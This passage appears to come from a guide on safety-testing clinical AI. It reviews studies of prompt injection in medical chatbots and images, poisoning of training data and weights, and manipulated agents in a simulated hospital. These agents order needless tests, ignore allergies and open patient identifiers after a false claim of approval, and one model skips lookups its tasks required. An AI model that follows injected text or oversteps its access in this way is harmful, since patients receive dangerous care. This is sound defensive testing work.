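| User's message | A patient's login, or only a web browser if the chatbot is public | Unsafe advice, an unjustified prescription request, or disclosure of someone else's data |
| Compromised software on the user's device | Control of a program, such as a browser extension, that can change messages | Unsafe advice to a patient who asked an honest question |
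| Uploaded document or image | A chance to create or alter the file before it reaches the hospital | A missed finding or a false summary |
| Note in the record | A login that can write to the record, or a way to get text copied into it | Errors in every later draft that uses the note, and possibly wrong orders |
| Retrieved web page | Control of a page that the system is likely to find | Bad advice to many users at once |
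| Description of a connected tool | Control of the code or company that supplies the tool | Unnecessary or harmful orders |
| Training data | A chance to add or change data before training | Wrong answers on a chosen subject wherever anyone uses the model |

A patient's own message is the easiest way to manipulate the system, but the hospital knows who sent it, and the sender can usually affect only their own care. A planted note is harder to arrange but more dangerous, because it can harm someone else, it stays in the record, and a clinician can trigger it later with a routine request for a summary.

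Vendors can sometimes close an attack route completely, which is better than relying on the model to resist. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) reports 500 attacks on two versions of a medical application, using five models. Testers attacked the original version through free-text fields in the record, through data attached to stored X-rays, and by altering network traffic from the user's device. They dropped the network attack for the redesigned version because its server no longer used anything from the user's device to build the model's instructions.

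### The Asan Medical Center study

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) tested whether hidden instructions could make models recommend unsafe treatments. The researchers were from Asan Medical Center in Seoul and other Korean institutions.

The researchers wrote 12 clinical scenarios, and five clinicians sorted these into three levels of harm. Moderate-harm scenarios included recommending red ginseng to a patient with diabetes, which could delay proper treatment. High-harm scenarios included recommending an opioid for a severe cough. Extremely high-harm scenarios included recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

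Each scenario was a six-turn conversation between a simulated patient and a model. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, and the patient asked for treatment. The researchers' software added hidden instructions to this third message. Some were adapted to the patient's details, while others cited invented studies or guidelines. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model made an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. The patient then asked about safety, and the sixth turn showed whether the model still gave the bad advice.

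The study used three small, cheap models. Each model went through each scenario three times with the attack and three times without it, which produced 108 attack dialogues and 108 controls.

| Model | Unsafe at the fourth turn | Unsafe at the sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 (100%) | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 (100%) | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 (83.3%) | 14 of 36 (38.9%) |
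| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) gives the 94.4% success rate next to the total of 216 conversations without mentioning the controls. A reader would infer about 204 successful attacks, twice the real number. The article also says that manipulated answers persisted in over 80% of cases for all three models, which is wrong for Claude 3 Haiku.

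In the control dialogues, where nobody interfered, the models gave unsafe recommendations at the fourth turn in only 4 of 108 cases (the paper's breakdown by scenario lists just one), so the attack caused nearly all the failures. The evidence that the effect persisted is weaker for opioids. At the sixth turn, the models still gave bad advice in 18 of 36 attacked dialogues, but they also gave mildly inappropriate advice in 10 of the 36 controls.

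The paper also seems to have swapped two of its results by harm level. It reports success in 33 of 36 extremely harmful cases and 42 of 45 highly harmful ones. However, the five extremely harmful scenarios account for 45 attacks and the four highly harmful ones for 36, so the correct rates are probably 93.3% for extreme harm and 91.7% for high harm. All 27 attacks at the moderate level succeeded, so the models were hardly more resistant when the advice was more dangerous.

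The follow-up, in October 2025, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then leading models. It covered only the thalidomide scenario, with hidden instructions in the patient's first message. The reported success rates were 100%, 100% and 80%, respectively, but each model was attacked only five times, so the rates differ by a single conversation. None of the 15 controls produced the unsafe recommendation.

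Five successes out of five are weak evidence of a 100% rate. An attack that worked only 55% of the time would produce the same result in about one of every 20 sets of five attempts. The follow-up does show that larger models could be manipulated in this way, which is alarming for a drug this dangerous. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times, but the researchers refined the attack before testing Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the results do not show that Sonnet is weaker.

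### What the study's assumptions mean for a hospital

The researchers altered the messages with their own software and did not have to break into anyone's device, so the 94.4% is the chance of an unsafe answer once an attacker has changed the messages. How often attackers manage to do this is unknown, but it is probably very rare for most patients.

A hospital cannot secure its patients' phones and home computers. Even a perfectly resistant model would not fully protect a patient whose browser an attacker controls, because the attacker could change the reply on the screen. On its own computers, the hospital can block unapproved browser extensions, and a penetration tester can check that the block works. The message assistant's vendor should also show clinicians exactly what text the model received. Otherwise, a clinician may see an ordinary question above a strange draft and be unable to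 tell why.

The assumption limits how the 94.4% can be interpreted more than it limits the threat, because an attacker can plant text in a referral letter without access to the patient's device.

Lee, Jun and colleagues also tested general models without a health record, a vendor's filters or a clinician to review the advice. A finished product could be safer. The refill tool might not accept thalidomide, and almost any doctor would question it for a pregnant patient. But a product could be more exposed, because each document it reads is another possible route for an attack. A hospital can't use the study to estimate its own system's failure rate, but it has good reason to ask the vendor for a similar test of the complete product, with controls and enough attempts to give a useful rate.

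That test should measure harm separately from whether the model follows the attacker's instructions. In the Asan study, a ginseng recommendation and a thalidomide recommendation each count as one successful attack. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) found in *MPIB*, a benchmark of medical prompt injection, that the rates of successful attacks and clinical harm can diverge. A vendor that reports a low attack success rate may therefore have a system that blocks many trivial attacks but is still vulnerable to the few that could kill someone.

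### Instructions hidden in images

Models that accept pictures can also read the words in them. Clusmann and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on 18 images, each showing a confirmed and highly suspicious cancer. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy pictures, photographs of skin and microscope slides. The researchers asked the models to describe each image, then repeated the request with an added instruction that would lead the models to overlook the cancer. They ran 594 attacks.

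| Model | Cancers missed without the attack | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the instructions were in the accompanying message, and others were in the image itself, including in lettering too faint or small for a person to notice easily. The inconspicuous text worked about as well as the obvious text against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was less effective against the two Claude models.

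Unlike the forged CT scans of 2019, which deceived both the radiologists and the AI, this attack leaves the tumour in the image, so a radiologist who looks can still find it. The danger is greatest when the model's output determines how soon anyone looks at the image. Most conventional image-reading models take no written instructions, so they are not exposed to this attack.

Even without an attack, the models missed 17% to 41% of obvious cancers, which would rule them out for diagnosis. The study included no healthy patients, so it can't show how often the models would report a cancer that wasn't there. The rise in missed cancers under attack is still too large to dismiss. The attack route is also realistic because, as Clusmann and colleagues point out, outside providers often produce a patient's images and send them to the hospital on a disc or through a server, sometimes with little protection.

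The researchers tried two defences, separately and together. One told the model to behave ethically, and the other had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. Neither helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The ethical instruction cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, which is still too high for a cancer clinic. A vendor that relies on a second model to catch attacks should have to show that the same hidden text doesn't work on both models.

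### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can change a model's training data can manipulate the model without access to the hospital. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, researchers added poisoned examples to the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. They used real patient data and tested disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment tasks. Both openly available and proprietary models were vulnerable, but their scores on medical benchmarks barely changed, so a hospital that measured accuracy on ordinary cases would probably not have detected the attack.

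*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, an analysis of earlier security studies, reports that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a model, regardless of the size of the dataset. If this is right, developers can't protect a model just by collecting more data. In the paper's hypothetical example, an insider adds about 250 images to a training set of a million (0.025%) so that an image-reading model misses early lung cancers in some groups of patients.

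Someone with access to a finished model can plant errors without changing the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They checked the result on 1,025 of these facts and found that the model still performed well on other medical tasks. This mainly concerns hospitals and vendors that download a model from a public site. They should get it from the original developer and verify that nobody has altered the file.

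Red teamers are poorly placed to find such tampering. If the planted error concerns one drug out of thousands, they may never ask about that drug. An audit is more useful here, as it is for other questions about the origin of data. It can reveal that hundreds of people were able to change the data and nobody kept a log, though it won't prove that the data is clean.

### When the system can act

An agent's order may go to a pharmacy or laboratory, and clinicians and other AI tools may later rely on false information the agent writes into the record. The same is true to a lesser degree of systems whose recommendations lead almost directly to an action, such as the one that recommends prescription renewals in Utah.

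*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security and AI officials in which 28% of health organisations had AI agents in production and 44% were piloting or testing new uses. 72% of respondents said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without the IT department's formal approval, and a hospital can't test an agent it doesn't know about. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, which sells digital security and so benefits from concern about the subject.

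Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built a simulated hospital in which agents could read records, order tests, prescribe drugs and prepare bills. In one set of tests, the user made an honest request and the hostile text came from somewhere else, such as a tool's description or the output of a tool. The team tried eight kinds of harm on eight combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that lets the model use tools. These four give an idea of the range:

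| Model and framework | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Prescribing despite an allergy | Prescribing a needlessly expensive drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 57.8% | 16.6% | 60.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 86.1% | 37.5% | 10.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 81.9% | 49.1% | 43.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 35.8% | 62.1% | 70.0% | 79.3% |

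As in Feier's tests, the average hides a dangerous weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate but was six times as likely as GPT-5.4 to ignore an allergy. It also completed fewer ordinary tasks than GPT-5.4, so some of its apparent resistance may just be failure to complete tasks.

The platform's own attacking agent had refined the attacks in advance, and some of them required control of a tool's description, which few outsiders would have. The rates are therefore weak evidence of the risk in everyday use, but they do suggest where the agents are weakest. Attacks worked best when each order was medically defensible on its own, such as a brand-name drug or one more scan. Attempts to make the agents order an absurd number of tests mostly failed.

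### What a test of an agent should observe

In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a manipulated agent correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids but also ordered a colonoscopy and an MRI scan that the patient didn't need. A grader who read only the diagnosis would have passed the agent. Other agents took the harmful action first and refused afterwards, so their written answers looked safe. The platform therefore checks what has changed in the simulated record. Testers of any agent should do the same and save every tool call (each request the model sends to other software) with its exact values.

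Reading a record doesn't change it, so testers also need the access log. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, ran 374,000 trials with five models on 100 synthetic patient records that contained traceable fake identifiers. In tasks that required clinical reasoning but no names or other identifiers, three of the models still opened the identifiers in 11.3% to 38.3% of trials. Under the strictest privacy instructions, the rate fell to between 1.3% and 6.7%. In about half to nine-tenths of the remaining cases, no identifier appeared in the answer, so only a record of the tool calls could have revealed the access.

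The most effective manipulation was an unsupported claim that someone had already approved the access. Even with privacy instructions in place, it led the three models to open identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a direct request. The study tested only attacks from the user, not instructions hidden in the records. US privacy law exempts treatment from its rule on minimum necessary access, so an unneeded lookup isn't automatically illegal.

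The other two models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers unnecessarily, but under one set of instructions it skipped 15.4% of the lookups its tasks required. A tester who counts only improper access would miss those skipped lookups and reward an agent that refuses to open anything. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.5 didn't open identifiers unnecessarily either, but the results show that it did so in 20.9% of trials under the loosest instructions, 0.51% under the next level, and none under the two strictest.

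Lee, Banerjee and Lee then added a check that reviewed each request for identifiers before it ran. They tried it only on DeepSeek V4 Pro, where it cut hidden access from 3.72% of trials to almost zero. It wrongly blocked about 1% of necessary requests, or less when a different model did the checking. The check used the same definition of "necessary" that the researchers used to score the results, so it would probably do worse in a hospital. A fixed rule based on the type of task worked at least as well as a model and is much easier to test.

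In another of Chen and colleagues' cases, the vendor's instructions told the agent to order fewer than 10 tests per patient. After a manipulative message, the agent ordered 34. If the ordering software had enforced the limit, the message could not have changed it.

The test environment also affects what testers can see. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a performance evaluation, lets agents create prescriptions, referrals and messages to patients in a test record, and logs every tool call and response. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses a server that acknowledges an order without saving it. Testers can then judge what the agent tried to do, but not whether a later safeguard would have stopped the order or whether the agent would have noticed its mistake in the record.

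For each attack on the message assistant, the testers should record:

- whether the hostile text reached the model
- which tools the model called, and with what values
- whose account it used, and whether that account needed the access
- whether anything blocked the action, and at what point
- whether the log shows the attempt clearly enough for someone to notice and trace it
- what changed in the record or the refill queue.

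Suppose the assistant tries to request a double dose in 30 of 100 attacks, and the refill tool rejects all 30. The attack success rate is 30% for the model alone and 0% for the model and tool together. The hospital needs both figures because a vendor may later connect the same model to a tool that doesn't reject double doses.

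## Testing whether clinicians catch a bad output

A fixed limit in the refill tool can block a double dose, but not a draft that tells a patient her chest pain is probably indigestion. The last safeguard against errors like that is the clinician who reads the draft. Hudes writes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that medical AI is deployed on this assumption, and Utah's prescription pilot also uses physician review. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a scholar's view that clinicians are the last line of defence and serve mostly in a "corrective role".

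The safety claim behind having a clinician review every draft is that clinicians stop most of the bad ones. Testers can check this by measuring the catch rate, the share of bad outputs that reviewers stop under working conditions. They have to know in advance which drafts are bad and let clinicians work at their normal pace. They also have to count a draft as stopped only if the error doesn't reach the patient, so a draft that a clinician edits for tone but sends with the wrong dose counts as a miss.

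### A model instructed to mislead

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care (intensive care for serious brain conditions). The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised neurocritical care cases with help from an AI model.

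Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions without knowing it. The model steered them towards correct options in the aligned condition and towards harmful ones in the adversarial condition. A consensus of experts determined which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Aligned model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
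| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages of decisions are based on 2,485 points at which the model had a target. The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). More experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. The other 49 did report something unusual, so a test should measure whether clinicians notice a problem separately from whether they avoid harmful decisions. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

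The 49% is more informative than the 190 of 225, which depends partly on how many chances each physician had to go wrong. Physicians avoided the harmful option about half the time, but in roughly a quarter of all decisions they chose a different wrong answer.

The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it used written cases. On a real ward, a nurse might object or a new test result might contradict the model, although the physician would also be busier. The baseline was a helpful assistant rather than no assistant, so the 47-point difference includes both the loss of good advice and the effect of bad advice.

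The largest limit is that the researchers told the model to mislead. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, contrasts this with the natural errors of everyday tools. The result is most relevant to an assistant that an attacker has taken over, for instance through prompt injection. It may overstate the danger from the message assistant, which writes one draft and doesn't argue with the clinician. Barrit and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise and authority can't make conversational AI safe "alone", and the evidence supports that wording.

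### Ordinary mistakes in drafted messages

A simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025, is much closer to the message assistant. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed those errors before "sending" the replies.

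epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions in the drafts. That is a catch rate of 25% to 35%, even without any attempt to persuade the physicians. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They missed a larger share of the errors than that, so some must have edited a draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of careful review will therefore overestimate its catch rate. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that researchers commonly measure how much the sent message differs from the draft, so a hospital could easily make this mistake.

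The study included only four errors, so a different four could have produced a very different rate. Review can also work much better than this. *For the record* (a review of voice technology for clinical notes) reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a doctor checking a note was in the room and can remember what the patient said. Even then, omissions are harder to catch, because the doctor has to notice something that isn't there.

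Clinicians also differ in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who use AI note-writing tools, 41% said they corrected nearly all the generated documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Some of the 16% may have better drafts. But a hospital that measures only its average catch rate could miss a few reviewers who catch almost nothing.

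### Trials of wrong advice

Randomised trials can separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half were given the original suggestions, and the other half were given suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases.

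The group given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The second group's score includes three cases with good advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the difference on those was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors couldn't have misled the rest.

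*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

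Showing the model's reasons doesn't reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

The best counterexample is a lung pathology trial in which the errors were the model's own. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, and that only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. It probably helps that pathologists look at the slide themselves whatever the model suggests, whereas a doctor clearing an inbox may never open the chart.

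These studies disagree about whether experience helps clinicians catch AI mistakes. It helped the radiologists, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also reports that experienced primary care physicians were more resilient when the AI was wrong. Barrit and colleagues found no clear protection from experience. Perhaps experts can check a single wrong suggestion against what they know, but have more trouble with a model that answers their objections.

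Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians deferred to the AI more often when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. This weakness matters for the message assistant because it drafts replies, so clinicians always see its suggestion first.

### From the catch rate to the patient

The rate at which dangerous drafts reach patients is the rate at which the model writes them multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. Suppose the message assistant writes 10,000 drafts and 200 of them (2%) are dangerous. If clinicians catch 90% of those, 20 reach patients. If they catch 30%, about the rate in the message simulation, 140 do. To make up for the weaker review, the vendor would have to cut the model's rate of dangerous drafts to a seventh.

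Clinicians are more likely to catch some kinds of error than others, so the model and the clinician do not act as two independent filters. Improving one does not necessarily multiply the benefit of the other.

The clearest evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI tool's answers with their sources and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

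In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when none of the tool's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one seemed to. The gap is very large, though the numbers are small and an unsure physician may be more likely both to find a source convincing and to switch to the tool's answer.

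Suppose 160 of the 200 dangerous drafts contain obvious errors and clinicians catch 90% of these, while the other 40 contain plausible errors and clinicians catch 35% of those.

| | Bad drafts | Caught | Reach a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 160 | 144 | 16 |
| Plausible errors | 40 | 14 | 26 |
| Total | 200 | 158 | 42 |

The overall catch rate is 79%. The vendor then adds a filter that removes all the obvious errors and none of the plausible ones, which cuts the number of bad drafts by 80%, from 200 to 40. If clinicians still caught 79%, about eight would reach patients, but 26 do, because the filter mostly removed errors that clinicians would have caught anyway.

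The two safeguards can also fail together because they rely on the same information. If another hospital's note wrongly lists a drug, the model will include that drug in the draft, and a clinician who checks the draft against the chart will find the same note.

Clinicians may also check less as the model improves. Bitterman, who co-wrote a study of AI-drafted replies, told Mass General Brigham that clinicians could miss harmful errors as they rely more on language models. If so, the catch rate measured in an assistant's first month may be higher than the rate in its second year.

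### How to test review safely

Testers should not plant errors in a live inbox, since participants in the message simulation missed most of the errors. They can use an isolated copy of the inbox with synthetic patients, as in a penetration test. The reviewers should be the clinicians who will use the assistant, including nurses if nurses approve drafts.

A pharmacist and a doctor can choose the errors, preferably starting with mistakes the assistant has made and its filters have missed. They can classify them using the scheme in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which separates accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rates the potential harm of each uncorrected error from 0 to 5. The test needs some errors that a clinician can find only by opening the chart.

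Participants should not know how many errors there are or where. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, researchers hid both facts from people reading chest X-rays and made the wrong recommendations plausible enough to need checking. But the error rate was 25% in that study, 22% in the message simulation, and 50% in the flawed group of the ChatGPT trial. Rates this high probably make people more alert than they would be when working through a real inbox.

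When fewer drafts are bad, clinicians must review more of them to measure the catch rate precisely. If 20 clinicians each review 100 drafts and two of every 100 are bad, they will see only 40 bad drafts in total. A measured catch rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, or more if clinicians differ a lot. A hospital could reasonably use a higher rate of bad drafts in most sessions and a realistic one in a few, to see how much the catch rate drops.

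Time pressure has to be realistic too. Physicians in the ChatGPT trial had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, which few clinicians can give to a portal message. Testers can look up the usual time per draft in the hospital's logs, set the session length to match, and add a few interruptions.

The control group should receive correct versions of the flawed drafts given to the test group. Otherwise testers can't tell whether a draft caused an error or the clinician would have made it anyway. A third group could write replies without drafts, which would show whether the assistant makes care safer on balance.

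For each draft, testers should record:

- detection: whether the clinician changed, questioned or discarded the faulty part
- correction: whether the final reply was safe, in the opinion of assessors who don't know which version the clinician received
- delay: how long the reply took, and how long urgent messages waited behind others
- false alarms: whether the clinician removed or altered something that was right.

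Delay belongs on the list because a correct reply about chest pain is of little use if it arrives the next day. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on a study of 146,000 portal conversations, reports that faulty drafts can also slow doctors down.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* also recommends recording the clinician's decision before the AI result appears, so that researchers can count how often clinicians change a right decision to a wrong one. In an inbox test, this step would probably raise the catch rate by making clinicians think first. Testers should use it only with a separate group, unless the hospital plans to require it in routine work.

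The same set-up can show whether a change to the screen improves review. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

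This is encouraging for such a simple change, but a green light on a wrong draft might reassure a clinician in the same way as a source that appears to support it. If a hospital adopts the idea, its tests should include some errors that the other models rate as safe.

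## What a test would need to show

A reproducible failure proves that a clinical AI system has a weakness, but a test that finds no failures is evidence of safety only against the attacks the testers tried, on the version they tested and under the conditions they set.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of finding an "existence proof". A language model's failure can be reproducible without happening every time. If the message assistant accepts a false dose in 5 of 20 runs, and in roughly as many when the testers repeat the 20 runs, the weakness is real, but the finding doesn't show how often patients would encounter it.

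Drug researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewing the harms of treatments, warns that "no events" does not mean the treatment causes none. Reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A vendor that reports "no unsafe drafts" should be able to answer similar questions.

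### The parts of an adequate result

The table sets out what a full result might contain for one claim about the message assistant. The details are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | When a patient wrongly reports a new dose, the assistant fails in fewer than 1% of cases, with 95% confidence |
| Version and configuration | The model version, the vendor's instructions, the retrieval settings and the refill limits in use at this hospital on the test dates |
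| Threat model | An honest patient with an ordinary login who misremembers what the doctor said |
| Access and effort | Two pharmacists and an engineer, ten working days, a patient's account, and a copy of the vendor's instructions |
| Control condition | The same messages with the correct dose |
| Definition of failure | The draft endorses, or the refill queue receives, a dose that nobody prescribed, with each case rated for likely harm |
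| Repeated runs | The number of scenarios, and the number of runs of each |
| Checked grading | An automated grader, with its error rates measured against pharmacists' judgements |
| Later safeguards | How many wrong requests the refill tool blocked, and how many wrong drafts clinicians stopped in a separate test |
| Retest after repair | The failed cases, new variations on them and the controls, all run on the repaired system |
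| Events that void the result | A new model, changed instructions, a new connected tool, or a real incident of the kind the claim rules out |

Testers should state what a test is meant to prove before they run it, because otherwise almost any result can look reassuring. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) include this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard they developed with 23 experts for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Much of its checklist would also suit medicine. Under the standard, developers should report which results would rule a danger in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote this down before the test.

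McCaslin and colleagues also ask for the exact model version and the safeguards that were active. Testing a model only with every filter on can make it look safer than it is, because someone may later find a way round the filters. The hospital needs results for the system as deployed, which a test of the vendor's public version can't provide. It would also benefit from a second set of runs with the filters off, to find out how much the system's safety depends on them.

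A threat model keeps testers from choosing attacks simply because they are clever. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how Microsoft's red team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the routes that could cause it. Their threat models include honest users as well as attackers. If both get the same harmful answer, the team considers the honest user's case probably worse. For the message assistant, testers would start with a patient fainting from a double dose, then look for the messages, notes or software faults that could cause it.

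Effort affects which weaknesses testers find, as well as how many. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reports that some testers with limited time focused on subjects where harmful answers were easy to get and neglected more complex risks. Crowdworkers and members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while some expert exercises lasted six or seven months. A statement that an assistant was red-teamed could refer to either kind of exercise. The FDA asks for similar details about testers, methods and duration in a penetration test report.

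Controls show whether the false dose caused the failure, and they identify an assistant that passes only because it refers every refill request to a doctor.

A test needs to define failure in clinical terms because crude definitions can misclassify answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes graders that treat the absence of a refusal as a successful attack, and so give high scores to incoherent answers. A medical grader could make the opposite mistake by passing any draft that ends with "ask your doctor", even if the draft endorses a double dose.

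Testers should also report separate figures for each later safeguard, since a good pass rate for the whole system may depend entirely on the refill limit.

A retest needs to cover more than the old failures because a repair may introduce new risks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. They recommend alternating attacks and repairs until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. The hospital can then use the list of events that void the result to tell when it has expired. The list takes very little effort to write and could go into the contract.

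### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* clean attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 300 attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. By the same calculation, ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 59 attempts without a failure. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 1% for 300 attempts.

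The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate could be far lower or even zero. Drug-safety staff use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. A hospital that wants more than 95% confidence can replace 0.05 with a smaller number. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this flexibility for early trials of treatments. At 99% confidence, 300 clean attempts give a bound of 1.5%.

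Ordinary error bars don't work when a test finds no failures. The usual formula assumes that results follow a bell curve, and it gives zero failures a margin of error of exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Resampling the results doesn't help either. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that when every group of results is identical, resampling produces an interval with no width, and that this is not evidence of certainty.

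The larger problem is usually independence. If the 300 attempts are 10 runs each of 30 scenarios, they contain less information than 300 different scenarios would. An assistant that correctly questions one patient's false dose will probably do so again when it receives the same message. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones and 1 if they always agree. With *m* runs per scenario, the effective sample size is:

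effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth 300 / 5.5, or about 55.

The grader causes a further loss. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true failure rate and the rate that a grader reports on average:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader detects. Since false alarms can only raise the reported rate, the true rate can't exceed the average reported rate divided by the sensitivity. If the grader detects 80% of failures, the testers should divide their upper bound on the reported rate by 0.8.

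| What the testers know | Calculation | 95% upper bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 independent attempts, no failures | 1 − 0.05^(1/300) | 1.0% | Exact if the attempts are independent and drawn at random from the messages the claim covers |
| They were 10 runs each of 30 scenarios, with ρ = 0.5 | 1 − 0.05^(1/54.5) | 5.3% | Approximate, because the correction was designed for averages, not for zero counts |
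| The grader detects 80% of failures | 5.3% / 0.8 | 6.7% | Approximate, because it treats the 80% as certain and the same for every kind of failure |

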